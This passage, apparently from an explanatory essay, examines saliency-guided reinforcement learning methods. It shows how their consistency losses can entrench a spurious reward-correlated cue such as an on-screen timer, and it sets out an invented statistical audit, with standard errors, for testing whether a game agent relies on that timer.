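3. Add a consistency term to the usual loss, which penalizes the network if the hidden pixels make a difference:

   L_C = E[(Q(s, a) − Q(s ⊙ M, a))²]

4. At intervals, also train the network to predict M from an altered copy of the screen, such as one blended with an unrelated photograph.

The agents learned five simulated control tasks against a fixed background. In the hardest test, videos replaced the background, the floor and the shadows. The new method scored 748 on average, compared with 468 for the best competing method and about 125 for soft actor-critic, the standard algorithm it builds on. The consistency term alone scored 362 and the prediction task alone 375, so combining them roughly doubled the score of either one.

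The method assumes that the initial saliency maps are "reasonably good". If a map favours the wrong cue, the consistency term can reinforce the mistake. As an invented example, suppose the estimate is Q = w₁x + w₂t, where x is the character's position and t is the timer. In training, x and t are always equal, and the correct value is x. The mask keeps whichever input has the larger weight.

With weights (0.4, 0.6), the estimate is perfect, so ordinary training would not change the weights. But the mask hides x, and the consistency term becomes the average of (w₁x)². This pushes w₁ down, while the usual loss pushes w₂ up to compensate, until the weights reach (0, 1). If the timer then stuck at zero, the estimate would be 0 instead of 40% of the right value. Starting from (0.6, 0.4), the same process would end at (1, 0) and remove the shortcut.

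An appendix to *Look where you look!* argues that poor early maps do little harm. The first maps are nearly random, so the mask keeps pixels scattered over the whole screen, which usually hold enough information to learn the true value. If the map favours confusing pixels, the ordinary loss then corrects the network. This argument holds for pixels that don't predict reward, but not for a timer that predicts reward perfectly in training, because relying on the timer doesn't increase the ordinary loss.

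The main experiments don't show whether the method resists a cue correlated with reward, because a fixed training background can't act as a clock. They show only that it resists new distractions. In a robot task that involved putting a peg into a box, the method also did worse than all three rivals in one of three altered versions, though it did best in the other two.

Later methods are circular in the same way. In *Focus On What Matters*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2024) train one model for the foreground and another for the background, then replace everything outside the learned foreground with random images. Their method scored 839 on a pole-balancing task with video backgrounds, compared with 717 for saliency-guided Q-networks. If the foreground mask leaves out a timer, the random images break the timer's link with reward. If the mask includes the timer, it becomes one of the few things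 the random images never replace, which could strengthen the agent's reliance on it. A 2026 successor, *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, also keeps the pixels that most affect the agent's own value estimate.

A related fault occurs in text classifiers that select a passage and then make a prediction from it. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) reports that the selection can add a false correlation even when the original data is clean.

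Gaze maps recorded from people avoid this feedback, because the agent's mistakes don't affect where a person looked. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that their gaze-trained agents performed reasonably in two Atari games with only 20% of the gaze data. In simulated driving, training with gaze improved on plain behavioral cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on unfamiliar ones, with one trained model per method.

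### An audit of an on-screen timer

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an agent in the running game relies on the timer. The numbers here are invented. The agent plays 200 episodes in each condition on its training levels, where the timer correlates with the pits as usual. Only the display differs between conditions, and there is no time limit that would make the timer relevant.

In one condition, a grey patch covers the timer, and in the control, an identical patch covers part of the sky. In the frozen condition, the timer always shows 0:00. In the randomized condition, it shows a new reading every second, drawn from those seen in training. In the timer-only condition, everything except the timer is black.

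A success rate p over n episodes has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard error of the difference between two success rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

| Condition | Successes | Success rate (standard error) | Difference from intact, in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 180 | 90% (2.1) | – |
| Control mask | 170 | 85% (2.5) | −5 (3.3) |
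| Timer masked | 120 | 60% (3.5) | −30 (4.1) |
| Timer frozen | 110 | 55% (3.5) | −35 (4.1) |
| Timer randomized | 90 | 45% (3.5) | −45 (4.1) |
| Timer only | 40 | 20% (2.8) | −70 (3.5) |

Masking the timer reduces performance by 25 points more than masking the sky (standard error 4.3, 95% interval about 17 to 33), so an unfamiliar patch can't explain the loss. Freezing or randomizing the timer adds no such patch but still reduces performance substantially. Randomizing appears to reduce it by 10 points more than freezing does, but this difference has a standard error of 5.0, so it could easily be smaller.

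The timer-only result needs its own comparison. If the agent finished 2% of episodes on a completely black screen, then 20% would show that the timer alone carries it through some of them. A low score in this condition would not clear the agent, because the screen is so unfamiliar. Other patterns would have led to other conclusions:

| Pattern | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Both masks lower success equally, and the other timer edits do no harm | Patches disturb the agent, and there is no sign that it uses the timer. |
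| Only the mask over the timer lowers success | The agent reacts to the missing display, not to its reading. |
| Only the randomized timer lowers success | The agent can play by watching the pits, but false readings also make it jump. |
| No change to the timer lowers success | Any reliance is too small to detect. With 200 episodes per condition, a loss of 5 points would often go unnoticed. |

As in Amidar, the developer can't tell a shortcut from confusion by success rates alone, so they should also record the agent's jumps in the randomized condition. If the agent jumps on flat ground 70% of the time when the display shows 0:12 and 5% of the time at other readings, it is following the timer.

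Using the same levels and random events in every condition makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose that 14 episodes succeed on the intact screen but fail with the control mask, and 4 do the reverse. The difference is still 5 points, but its standard error is now

√(14 + 4 − (14 − 4)²/200) / 200 ≈ 2.1 points

instead of 3.3. This suggests that the patch itself does a little harm, which is why the timer mask needed a control.

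These standard errors measure variation between episodes, not between training runs, so they apply only to this agent. To decide whether to hide the timer from future agents, the developer would have to train several agents with the timer visible and several with it hidden, test them all on new levels, and count each trained agent as one observation.
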